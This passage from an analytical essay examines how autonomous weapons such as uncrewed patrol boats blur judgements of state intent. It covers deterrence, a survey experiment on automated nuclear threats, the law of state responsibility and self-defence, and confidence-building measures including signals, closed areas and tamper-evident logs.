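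That is hard because an outsider usually can't check whether a boat can still receive orders. Panter adds that an owner might falsely claim that a vessel can't be recalled, to gain the bargaining advantage while secretly keeping the ability to recall it. This is safer than giving up control, so a sensible rival will expect it and discount the announcement, much as it discounts claims of accident. A public demonstration would help a little, since it could show that the boat can act alone, but it couldn't show that the navy has removed every receiver.

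The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, shows how long such doubts can last. By most accounts, if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and the leadership did not respond, it passed launch authority to lower-ranking officers, so even the nearest thing to a real doomsday machine left the last step to people. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that specialists still disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it. A government facing a similar claim in a crisis would have only days to settle the question.

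Commitment also goes wrong if both drivers throw out their steering wheels, or if one side gives way and the machine carries on anyway. Schelling held that a threat works only if the other side is also assured that it will be safe if it complies. Leys describes a hypothetical war in which the United States sends autonomous submersibles into the South China Sea with orders to sink Chinese warships, and then loses its satellites. During a ceasefire, one of the submersibles sinks a cruiser. American officials admit that they cannot call the submersibles off until they restore communications, and China breaks off the talks. The loss of contact that made the threat believable also prevents the United States from guaranteeing a ceasefire.

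A state could keep control of its autonomous weapons until a chosen moment. Leys considers armed machines in South Korea that would attack if enough North Korean troops crossed the border, and would cut themselves off from American commanders as soon as their software triggered a strike. The United States could still change its mind before then. But a software fault or a large military exercise could trigger a strike by mistake, and nobody could then correct it.

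### An experiment on automated nuclear threats

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether people give way more readily to a threat when a computer will carry it out. Horowitz also co-wrote the 2021 report that set out the signalling problem. The experiments in Britain used an invented crisis in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

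In the first study, in September 2023, 800 members of the public read the scenario. About half read that Putin would make the final decision to launch. The others read that Russia's AI would have the final say and would launch automatically when its warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. The automated version raised the perceived chance of a Russian nuclear strike by an average of 12.3 percentage points, and the perceived risk of an accidental launch by more than 13 points. Among those who read it, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 per cent of the others.

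A second study, with about 1,060 people, dropped the sentences about who had the final say. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

The third study, in October 2024, involved 117 members of Parliament. Each first read a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, then both explicit threats in random order.

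| Average answer from the MPs | Vague warning | Explicit nuclear threat | Explicit threat with automated launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Reluctance to cross the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of an accidental Russian launch | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation made almost no difference to whether the MPs believed the threat, but support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower when the launch was automatic, a net shift of ten or eleven MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought voters would more easily forgive them for backing down from a machine.

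The results give limited support to the theory that automation makes a threat more effective by making it more believable. Neither the second nor the third study clearly found both results: automation made the threat more believable in the second and more effective in the third. The MPs also saw both versions side by side, which may have suggested to some that their answers should differ. Making the nuclear threat explicit had a more consistent effect. In the first study, 35 per cent of the public thought a nuclear strike likely after the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat of either kind.

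In the patrol boat experiment, respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the automated system was switched on. *Delegating Destruction* (2026), the published version of the research, leaves the effect of doubt on this point to later studies. The experiment therefore shows what might happen once a rival believes control has been handed to the machine, but does not test how a government could persuade the rival of this. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that any chance above zero might help the threat. That is plausible for nuclear weapons, but much less so for a boat with one gun.

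### When doubt helps

Uncertainty about intent can also help two governments that would rather not fight, because they can agree to call the shot an accident without either looking weak. Leys writes, "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb." His 2020 article cites the political scientist Christine Fair, who argued that India and Pakistan calmed their 2019 crisis partly by telling their own publics falsehoods. President Trump's remark that year about a "loose and stupid" Iranian officer served a similar purpose. Leaders in these cases did not have to believe the story, as long as it was hard to disprove.

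Horowitz raises the related possibility that leaders who know AI adds to the risk of accidents will become more careful about where they use it. He also warns that researchers do not yet have the evidence to say how AI affects stability between nuclear powers.

A convenient excuse helps only governments that want one, and Leys expects that some leaders would retaliate anyway to protect their credibility. In the scenario with the submersibles, the war starts when an American drone attacks a Chinese radar and the clash destroys both machines along with their records. Each side accuses the other, and the missing evidence makes matters worse.

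In the earlier worked example, the neighbour ended up 90 per cent sure that the crewed boat's owner wanted the attack if the owner did want it, and 4 per cent sure if the owner did not. For the autonomous boat, the figures were 67 and 47 per cent. Whether that doubt calms the neighbour depends on which mistake it fears more.

| Cost of ignoring an attack ÷ cost of punishing an accident | Neighbour's response to the crewed boat | Neighbour's response to the autonomous boat |
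|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (the neighbour mainly fears a needless fight) | Retaliates only after the wanted attack | Does not retaliate in either case |
| 3 (the neighbour mainly fears looking weak) | Retaliates only after the wanted attack | Retaliates in both cases |

With these illustrative numbers, doubt restrains a reluctant government but makes a fearful one more dangerous. It also produces unfair results, shielding an owner that ordered an attack and exposing one that did not.

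### Cheap machines and more probing

Even if doubt made each incident less likely to lead to war, it could still make war more likely by increasing the number of incidents. Leys imagines American fighters patrolling disputed airspace with uncrewed escorts, one of which rams a Chinese drone that has come too close. In his scenario, both governments respond by sending more uncrewed patrols. He concludes that autonomy may make such crises "more likely but less dangerous", as Lin-Greenberg later concluded about drones. If, for example, incidents became three times as frequent and each were half as likely to lead to war, the total risk would rise by about half.

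Panter worries that a navy that thinks of its uncrewed vessels as harmless may send the extra patrols closer to a rival's coast and defences, and that the rival may see the patrols as preparation for an attack. Small underwater drones that carry sonar but no weapons are the most serious case. If they spread widely enough to locate a rival's nuclear-armed submarines, the rival may fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to use its missiles first.

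Deniability makes it more tempting to probe a rival's defences. A government that sends a drone over a border learns which radars switch on and how quickly fighters arrive, and if anyone complains it can blame a navigation error. Polish investigators reportedly lean towards the view that the drones of September 2025 were such a probe. A drone flight is easier to excuse than a crewed one, but the excuse becomes less believable each time it is used. A rival that has accepted it nine times may treat the tenth incursion as an attack, even if that one really is a navigation error.

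### Who answers for the machine

International law is fairly firm that a state is responsible for its forces even when they exceed their orders. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed articles on state responsibility that courts widely treat as a statement of existing law. Under Article 4, whatever an organ of the state does counts as an act of the state, and armed forces are such an organ. Article 7 extends this to organs that exceed their authority or disobey instructions, as long as they are acting in their official capacity. The Soviet Union was therefore responsible for the U-2 that its generals shot down over Cuba without permission, and President Pezeshkian's apology did not free Iran of responsibility for units that had acted on their own.

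Some writers think these rules are hard to apply to autonomous weapons. Albader (2023) finds state responsibility clear when a government misuses such a weapon, but less clear when the weapon malfunctions and attacks indiscriminately against the government's wishes. Leys (2020) expects states to argue that a machine acting outside the authority they gave it was not acting for them. He says states would have an interest in making this argument and could keep the limits of the machine's authority secret, but he does not say the argument would be right.

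The argument is weak in most cases. The navy is an organ of the state, even though the boat is not, and the state is responsible for the navy's decisions to arm the boat, set its rules and send it to the shoal. The Commission's articles excuse a state when an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it impossible to obey the law, but not if the state accepted the risk of such an event. A navy arguably accepts that risk when it sends out an armed machine that it may be unable to reach. The argument is stronger if a third country hacked the boat and aimed the gun, because the owner could then say with some justification that the shot was the hacker's act.

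A state responsible for wrongful conduct must stop it and repair the harm. But someone must first show that the state broke a particular rule, and lawyers disagree about whether a state can accidentally break the rule against using force. Just Security's *Drones Over Europe* examines this question using the example of a drone that hit a residential building in Galați, Romania, on 29 May 2026 and injured two people. Romania's president identified it as a Russian Geran-2 and suggested that Ukrainian air defences had knocked it off course. Marko Milanovic and Russell Buchan hold that the prohibition in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter does not depend on the state's intent, while Christian Henderson considers intent essential. Erin Pobjie takes a middle position, that the state must at least have intended the action, though the text leaves open whether it must also have intended the effect.

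In Pobjie's view, much depends on how one describes the action. The patrol boat's owner intended to send it on patrol but did not intend it to fire. The article itself leans towards requiring some form of intent and points out that no state had accused Russia of an unlawful use of force over Galați. Just Security acknowledges that this silence is weak evidence about the law, because a government may keep quiet to avoid a larger conflict.

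### Whether the neighbour may shoot back

Article 51 of the UN Charter lets a state defend itself by force "if an armed attack occurs". An armed attack is graver than other uses of force, so a state may be the victim of an unlawful act and still have no right to respond with force. Whether an unintended strike can be an armed attack is disputed, and both sides rely on the same case.

The case, known as Oil Platforms, arose from the war between Iran and Iraq. In October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and injured six of its crew. Three days later the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms. In April 1988 a mine damaged an American warship, the *Samuel B. Roberts*, and injured ten sailors, and the United States destroyed more platforms as part of an operation that also sank Iranian naval vessels. Iran sued, and the International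 Court of Justice (2003) found that none of the attacks on the platforms qualified as self-defence.

Those who think an armed attack requires intent point to what the Court said about the weapons. It reasoned that a missile fired from more than 100 km away could not have been aimed at that particular tanker and was simply programmed to hit some target in Kuwaiti waters. It also found no proof that whoever laid the mine that struck the *Bridgeton*, another American-flagged tanker, specifically meant to damage that ship or any other American ship. An autonomous boat resembles these weapons because people release it without knowing what it will meet. On this reading, if the boat fired because of a fault, the neighbour may demand compensation but may not attack the owner's navy in self-defence.

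Leys (2020) extends the argument using an earlier case, brought by Nicaragua, in which the Court distinguished between sending armed bands into another country, which can be an armed attack, and supplying weapons, which is not. If autonomous systems count as weapons, he suggests, a strike that no commander directly ordered might not be an armed attack either. He admits that this invites scepticism. The scepticism is justified, because a navy that sends out its own armed boat does not hand the decision to shoot to anyone outside the state, as it would by supplying rifles to a rebel group.

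The opposing view is that whether something counts as an armed attack depends on what happened, not on what anyone intended. Article 51 does not mention intent. The Court also did not rule out that the mining of a single military vessel might be enough to justify self-defence, without adding that the mine must have been meant for that vessel. Its remarks about aim can be read more narrowly, as concerning whether the United States was the target at all, in waters full of other countries' ships. That question does not arise when a boat fires at a clearly marked coastguard ship.

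The second reading is more convincing, partly because the Court had other reasons for its decision. It found the evidence against Iran inadequate and the American response unnecessary and, in April 1988, disproportionate. Requiring the victim to prove intent, as the first reading does, would also let a state send machines to do its fighting, deny having ordered each shot, and leave its rival without a lawful response. A false claim of accident would then succeed in court even after other governments had stopped believing it.

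Whichever reading is right, the standard of proof is hard for a victim to meet. The Court placed the burden on the United States, whose evidence included satellite pictures, fragments from similar missiles, and a Kuwaiti officer's statement made ten years after the event. Searchers had also found other mines near the damaged warship, and their serial numbers matched those of Iranian mines. The Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". In the patrol boat case, the neighbour knows whose boat it was, but under the first reading the neighbour would also need evidence of what the owner intended.

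The rules of necessity and proportionality narrow the gap between the two readings. A ship under fire has a strong case for shooting back at the boat, because nothing else will stop it. Once the boat has returned to port and the owner has taken the rest out of service, a strike on the owner's naval base is hard to call necessary, even if the shot was an armed attack. The hardest case falls between these two, when a software fault caused the shot and forty sister boats with the same software are still at sea. The neighbour may then reasonably fear another attack that nobody intends.

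In the version where the coastguard fired into the empty boat's hull, the owner might say that the boat was defending itself. But Leys (2020) argues that if an attack endangers only a machine, and returning fire would endanger people, proportionality may require the machine to hold its fire. Other experts think that an attack on property alone can justify self-defence. If Leys is right, a navy's general order for an empty boat to return fire will sometimes be unlawful to carry out.

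## Ways to make intent easier to verify

After a genuine accident, the patrol boat's owner wants the neighbour to believe its denial, and the neighbour would rather not start a fight over a software fault. Both governments therefore benefit from better evidence, even if they agree on nothing else about the shoal. They have to arrange for that evidence before the boat sails, because neither will trust a procedure that the other first proposes during a crisis.

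CNAS noted in 2021 that confidence-building measures generally work through transparency, notification and monitoring. To help a neighbour judge intent, they must also provide evidence that is more common after accidents than after ordered attacks. Some common proposals do this fairly well, but others only add another statement the neighbour can't check.

### Hotlines and military talks

A hotline lets the coastguard ask somebody ashore about a boat with no crew to hail. If the owner's duty officer rings the neighbour's naval headquarters ten minutes after the shot and says that the boat has been out of contact since noon and has instructions to return fire, the neighbour's captain can move away and stop firing warning shots. That may save lives even if the explanation is false. A government that planned the attack could have prepared the same story, so the call is most useful if it includes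 something the neighbour can check, such as whether the boat was transmitting after noon, which its listening stations may have recorded.

India's handling of a stray missile shows how a government can waste the chance to show that a launch was accidental. On 9 March 2022 an Indian unit launched a BrahMos cruise missile by mistake, and it came down well inside Pakistan without killing anyone. India said nothing in public for two days, then blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. Pakistan complained that nobody had warned it and asked for a joint investigation, but did not get one. India dismissed three air force officers that August, long after the crisis had ended. The crisis had passed quietly mainly because Pakistan chose to wait.

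Answers given over a hotline can also be false, whether through deceit or ignorance. In February 2018 American officers in Syria used one to ask their Russian counterparts about a force advancing on an American position near Deir ez-Zor. The Russians said that it wasn't theirs. American aircraft then attacked the force and killed Russian mercenaries who were part of it. Outsiders still do not know whether the Russian officers lied or didn't know, but either way the denial left the mercenaries unprotected. The patrol boat's owner would face a similar choice, because if it said that the boat was out of control, it could hardly object when the coastguard sank it.

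A hotline is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. CNAS thinks that Beijing treats military links as a reward for less hostile behaviour, although they are most useful when relations are at their worst. Regular talks between officers help a little, because officers who meet every year are more likely to know whom to call and to answer when called.

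### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

In the 1960s American and Soviet crews often harassed each other at sea, and ships collided. The two governments responded in May 1972 with the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required captains to follow the international collision regulations, keep clear of the other side's formations, use agreed signals, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. It did not limit the size or location of either fleet. The two navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés and met every year to review complaints.

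In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre suggested a similar agreement for autonomous systems. In the patrol boat case, its most useful rule would probably be the one about aiming. If the boat must keep its gun pointing forward unless it has detected an attack, the coastguard can film a violation before anybody fires. The agreement would also give the neighbour a record of normal conduct. If the owner's boats had followed the rules in two hundred encounters and one then broke them, the neighbour would know that something unusual had happened, though not whether the cause was an order or a fault.

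Copying the 1972 text would leave out the patrol boat, because that agreement covered the high seas and both governments claim the water around the shoal. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which Pacific navies adopted in 2014, applies to naval vessels but not to coastguards. A new agreement would have to cover both naval and coastguard ships and include the usual clause that nothing in it affects either side's claims.

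An adversary can exploit a machine that always follows rules of this kind. If a boat always gives way as the collision regulations require, the neighbour's captains could push it off the shoal without breaking any rules by repeatedly approaching from the side that has priority. A human captain would notice the pattern after a few approaches.

### Lights, markings and broadcasts

Ships already have a signal for when they cannot manoeuvre as the rules require. A ship in this condition, called "not under command", shows two red lights, one above the other, at night or two black balls by day. Ships' radio position broadcasts also include a code for this condition. In American airspace, a drone that loses its control link can switch its transponder to code 7400 so that air traffic controllers know nobody is steering it.

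CNAS recommends standard signals for uncrewed systems, including one showing that the owner has lost control. If the patrol boat lit a warning lamp when its radio link failed, the coastguard captain would know at once that calling the base was pointless. If the boat then fired, the neighbour's leaders would have some evidence that no last-minute order had reached it.

A dishonest owner can light the lamp first and then order the attack. The neighbour might expose this by detecting a transmission to the boat, but satellite transmissions are hard to pick up. A better approach would be to attach a penalty to the signal, such as an agreement that anyone may disable or tow away an armed boat that shows it. An owner who lied would then lose the boat, while one who had really lost control should welcome the help.

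Navies would dislike the towing rule, with some reason. In December 2016 a Chinese crew took an American underwater glider from the sea off the Philippines. China said it had acted to protect passing ships from an unidentified device, and returned the glider five days later. Under the towing rule, a neighbour could jam a boat's link, wait for the lamp to come on, and legally collect the boat. Limiting the rule to boats that have already fired or are about to hit something would reduce the temptation to do this.

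A light that shows whether a person or the software is in charge would help less, because outsiders can't verify who is in charge and control may change several times during a patrol. Strangers can also forge broadcasts. In June 2021, false position reports put the British destroyer *Defender* close to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while webcams showed it moored in Odesa. A digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, would stop strangers from faking the boat's broadcasts, but the owner could still sign false ones.

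### Areas closed to armed uncrewed systems

Both governments could agree to keep armed uncrewed craft out of a strip around the shoal and patrol it with crewed ships only. The neighbour would then need to know very little about the boat's software, because anyone with radar and a camera could record an armed uncrewed boat crossing the line. The boat's location would also become a clue to intent, since it could be in open water for many reasons but would be in the closed area only if someone had sent it there or it had strayed off course.

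In September 2018, North and South Korea agreed to close strips of airspace along their border, banning drones within 10 to 15 kilometres of it. In December 2022, five North Korean drones flew south, and one reached the northern edge of Seoul. South Korea sent drones north in reply. Nobody disputed what the rule was, but the rule could not show what North Korea wanted. The South suspended the no-fly zones in November 2023, after the North launched a spy satellite, and the North then abandoned the whole agreement.

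The line that the boat must not cross can itself cause problems. A third country could steer the boat across it with false satellite signals, and the neighbour would see a clear violation even though the third country had attacked both parties. An owner might also unilaterally declare a closed area, with its boundary along the edge of the waters it claims, and present acceptance of the safety rule as acceptance of the claim. And what looks from a distance like a survey boat may have a gun under a cover.

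### Published rules of behaviour

If the owner had announced that its boats return fire, the coastguard would not have fired across this one's bow. If the owner had instead announced that its boats never fire first and never respond to a single warning shot, the neighbour could have ruled out a standing rule as the reason the boat fired, leaving an order, a fault or interference.

If the owner published all the boats' rules, the neighbour would also learn when it could safely board one. The owner could instead publish a limit on what the boats will do and keep the rest secret. For example, the statement "Our uncrewed vessels will not fire on a ship that has not hit them" rules out firing in response to warning shots without revealing how a boat deals with boarders.

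At first the published rule is only a promise, and routine encounters would seldom test it. An owner could follow the rule for two years so that one deliberate shot would look like a malfunction. That seems a long time to wait for a single shot, but less so if the target were a warship.

### The order that CNAS recommends

The 2024 CNAS report arranges such measures in three steps, each building on the one before. The United States should begin with a declaration of its own about how its uncrewed systems will behave, coordinated with similar declarations by allies and partners such as Japan, Australia, the Philippines and Indonesia. Then it should negotiate a "minimalist" set of measures with China through the maritime talks that the two militaries already hold. Only after that should it seek a fuller agreement, under which both sides would

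- provide radio frequencies on which crewed ships and aircraft can reach uncrewed ones, where feasible
- refrain from blinding uncrewed systems' navigation and collision sensors or their control links
- fly uncrewed aircraft in a way that minimises danger to other aircraft
- keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed ships, aircraft and submarines
- be free to exempt their uncrewed systems from everything except the nuclear rule, at any time and for as long as they need.

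The report also recommends defining areas that could be closed to armed uncrewed systems. It covers a period five to fifteen years ahead, ending no later than 2039.

The order makes sense because the first step doesn't need China's consent. CNAS also argues that whoever describes a problem first tends to shape the rules that follow. But China may see a declaration by the United States and its allies as a rule written against it, and would then begin the second step with a grievance.

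The opt-out at all three steps would let a government suspend the rules one day and attack the next. The suspension would still be a clue to intent, because it would give the neighbour a day's warning that somebody in authority was preparing for trouble. If the owner's boats attack with no suspension in force, the owner has either broken its word or suffered an accident. The opt-out would become worthless only if governments suspended the rules so often that nobody noticed.

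### Tamper-evident records

None of these measures shows the neighbour what happened inside the boat. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a way to do that in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). They wanted to verify a treaty that would require a person to order every attack, but a government could fabricate a record of the order afterwards. So they proposed logging what the sensors showed and what the operator ordered, publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the log, and opening the log to inspectors if somebody later questioned the attack.

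A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file of any length. One widely used formula, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one character of the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint, or to work backwards from the fingerprint to the file. By publishing a fingerprint of the log, a government therefore commits itself to one version without revealing the contents.

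On the patrol boat it might work like this:

1. Every minute the boat records its position, camera and radar data, the software's conclusions, and any order it has received. The operator signs each order with a secret key.
2. The boat adds a random number to the record. Without one, the neighbour could guess likely contents, such as "no order received", and test whether their fingerprint matched.
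3. It then computes a fingerprint that also covers the previous minute's: Fₙ = H(Fₙ₋₁, rₙ, recordₙ), where H is the formula, r the random number and n the minute. Because each fingerprint depends on the last, nobody can later remove or rewrite a minute without changing all that follow.
4. The boat sends out the fingerprint, and the owner publishes it or deposits it with a neutral body that notes the time.
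5. After an incident, inspectors receive the records and random numbers for the disputed minutes, recompute the fingerprints and compare them with the published ones.

The fingerprints take up about 46 kilobytes a day, so even a poor radio link can carry them. Step 4 fails if there is no link at all, and the patrol boat was out of contact when it fired. Its owner could therefore have rewritten everything recorded since the last published fingerprint before anyone saw it. To prevent this, the boat could broadcast its fingerprints to every ship nearby. The coastguard would then have the proof in its own radio log and would not have to trust the owner or anyone else. But if the boat sinks with its records, the fingerprints are useless because there is nothing left to compare them with.

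| What the verified log shows | Explanation it supports | What remains doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| A signed order to fire on the ship | Ordered attack | Whether the operator had permission, or somebody had stolen the key |
| No order, a detected shot, and a return-fire rule | Standing rule in the wrong setting | Whether somebody chose the rule in the hope of this result |
| Gunfire that the coastguard's own recordings contradict | Malfunction or enemy interference | Which of the two it was |
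| A gap of four minutes | None | Whether a fault or the owner caused it |

The method proves that nobody has altered the log since the boat sent out the fingerprint, but it can't prove that the log was true or complete. A boat receiving false satellite signals will record the wrong position. Someone could also send an order through a second receiver that the logging software does not monitor.

This makes the method better at proving that an order existed than that none did. Gubrud and Altmann needed proof of an order, because under their treaty a government would defend itself by showing that a person had been in charge. The patrol boat's owner, however, has to show that nobody told the boat to fire. To show this convincingly, the owner would also have to fingerprint the software and standing instructions before departure, and let inspectors confirm that the boat was running that version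 and had no hidden receiver.

Even imperfect records could matter a great deal. In the earlier worked example, the neighbour put the chance that the autonomous boat's owner had wanted the attack at 47 per cent. Suppose that owners can and do open a clean log after six in ten unwanted shots, and that they manage to fake one after one in ten wanted attacks. A clean log divides the odds that the attack was wanted by six, and the chance falls to 13 per cent. The neighbour would then retaliate only if ignoring a real attack were nearly seven times as bad as punishing an accident, up from 1.1 times. If the owner does not open a clean log, the chance rises to 67 per cent. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones, but the rise to 67 per cent would worry an honest navy, because four in ten innocent owners would face it.

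An innocent navy has plenty of reasons to refuse to share the boat's log. Like an inspection of the boat, the log would show an enemy how far the sensors can see and what fools the software. It may also contain evidence for a lawsuit or a war crimes trial. The navy can limit some of this exposure if the boat computes a cryptographic hash of each item in the log, and then a hash of the list of hashes. The navy can then reveal whether an order arrived at 14:07 while keeping the radar data sealed. Inspectors from a neutral country could look at the rest and report only their conclusion. But the neighbour will suspect whatever stays sealed, and it needs the sensor data to tell a malfunction from a return-fire rule.

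Researchers have lately put more effort into checking AI in data centres than on weapons. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025), for example, examines how states could check one another's compliance with agreements on AI. A data centre stays in one place and draws a conspicuous amount of power, so inspectors can visit it and attach instruments. Few navies would let a rival inspect a boat or attach instruments to it. Recent progress in cameras is easier to apply to weapons. Several manufacturers now sell models that digitally sign each picture as they take it, and a coastguard that used one would find it easier to show that its film of the shooting was not a fake.

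### Why states might break the rules anyway

On 14 March 2023 two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper, a large remotely piloted drone, over the Black Sea. The fighters dumped fuel on the drone and flew close in front of it. One of them then struck its propeller, and the American operators brought the drone down in international waters. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had lost control in a sharp turn. Two days later the Pentagon released video from the drone showing the passes, a break in the picture, and then a bent propeller blade.

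The 1972 agreement, which tells pilots to take great care when approaching the other side's aircraft, was still formally in force between the two countries. CNAS concludes that confidence-building measures would probably not have prevented the collision, because they cannot stop a state that wants to break them. That reasoning applies to the harassment, which was plainly deliberate, but it is less clear whether the collision was. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, said the next day that he was sure the aggressive flying was intentional but not yet sure about the contact. Few pilots would choose to hit a propeller with their own aircraft. Punishing the pilots might have indicated that Russia had not intended the collision, but its defence minister decorated them, which suggested approval.

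The video disproved the Russian account of what happened, though it did not settle what the pilots intended. Rules help in a similar way even when states break them, because the argument is then about a particular breach rather than about what is normal. But rules can also make a crisis worse. CNAS warns that a government may treat a violation as grounds for retaliation, and that one broken rule can undermine others. India and China had agreements to keep weapons away from their disputed border, yet their troops still fought deadly clashes from 2020. The soldiers used fists and clubs, and more might have died if the agreements had not discouraged firearms. Both sides now regularly violate the agreements, and some Indians consider them nearly meaningless.

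The 1972 agreement has a better record. According to CNAS, it reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions between the two navies without ending them. A thaw in relations may have helped at first, but the navies kept meeting in the early 1980s, when relations were bad and most other military contacts had lapsed. The best-known breach came in February 1988, when Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, in waters that the Soviet Union claimed as territorial. The agreement arguably did not apply there, and in 1989 the two governments issued a joint interpretation of the right of passage through such waters. So the agreement failed where the two states disagreed about whose water it was, and the patrol boat works in disputed water every day.

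### Helping the enemy, and China's doubts

Officers object that lights and markings help an enemy. A jammer's crew could see from a lost-control lamp that the jamming had worked, and a captain who saw a mark showing that nobody was aboard would know he could fire without killing anyone. Warships already handle a problem like the first by showing navigation lights in peacetime, when a collision is more likely than an attack, and switching them off in war. The rules for uncrewed craft could also lapse in war, as the CNAS opt-out allows. The second problem is harder to solve, because the experiments on drone losses suggest that people shoot more readily at an empty vehicle, and they may do so in peacetime, when the mark is on display.

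China's objection is to inspection. CNAS, drawing on work by the Chinese arms control specialist Tong Zhao, reports that Chinese experts tend to think verification favours the stronger party, and that some believe the United States misused it to pry into Soviet society. Beijing prefers to establish trust before verification, while Western governments usually hope that verification will produce trust. Beijing also prefers multilateral arrangements to bilateral ones. These views favour measures that each side can check from its own ships, such as lights, closed areas and conduct in encounters. The tamper-evident log is the least suitable measure, because an inspector must eventually examine it. A government could still publish the log's fingerprints without promising to open it, and decide after an incident whether to reveal the contents in order to be believed.

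Writing rules too early is also risky. CNAS pointed out in 2021 that governments a century ago foresaw the dangers of aerial bombing and poison gas, but often wrote rules that did not suit the weapons as they developed. The 1972 agreement partly avoided this problem by regulating conduct, which changes more slowly than equipment, and by bringing the officers back every year to discuss what had gone wrong.

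### Where the talks stand

The widest negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution urging the convention's members to move on to negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it, and nine countries abstained (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

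The convention's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Instead, its group of governmental experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers such weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published by an advocacy group that wants a treaty, reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions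 to accept negotiations of any kind. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The Geneva talks are about human control and the protection of people in war, so even a strong treaty would have addressed a somewhat different problem from how one government interprets another's patrols. A rule that a person must approve each attack would help a neighbouring state, because someone would have intended every shot. But the neighbour would have to believe that the weapon's owner kept the rule when the weapon lost radio contact. Gubrud and Altmann were trying to solve this problem, and the experts could take up their idea if they include record-keeping in the instrument.

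The United States and China have done more on communication. Their presidents' summit in Washington in September produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but the two governments issued matching statements announcing a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). It is unclear whether the incident channel would handle a shot from a patrol boat. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described it as a way to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving either side's models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements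 do not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

The older military channels are closer to what is needed. U.S. and Chinese officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed more ways to communicate quickly in a crisis, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Later that month, the two navies met in Shanghai, where they reviewed how each side had followed the existing rules for encounters at sea and in the air and chose topics for 2027, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. Neither account mentions uncrewed systems, but the Shanghai talks are the forum where CNAS wanted Washington to propose its minimalist measures, and that forum now meets regularly.

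Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement is known from his account, and neither side has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The declaration the two presidents signed with Vladimir Putin the same day promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but does not mention AI (full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). A single shot from a patrol boat would not count as a major military operation unless a response to it escalated the incident.

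Merchant shipping may settle some of the practical details first. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency that sets shipping rules, has been writing a safety code for autonomous cargo ships. In early 2024 CNAS expected a voluntary version in 2025 and a mandatory one in 2028. By June 2025 the organisation was planning to adopt the voluntary code in May 2026 and bring the mandatory one into force on 1 January 2032. By then, more than half of the fifteen years CNAS allowed for a full agreement with China will have passed. The code will not bind navies, but the collision regulations apply to warships on the high seas. So if merchant practice leads to a standard light for a ship with nobody aboard, naval officers will have to learn to read it, and may find it awkward if their own uncrewed ships don't carry one.
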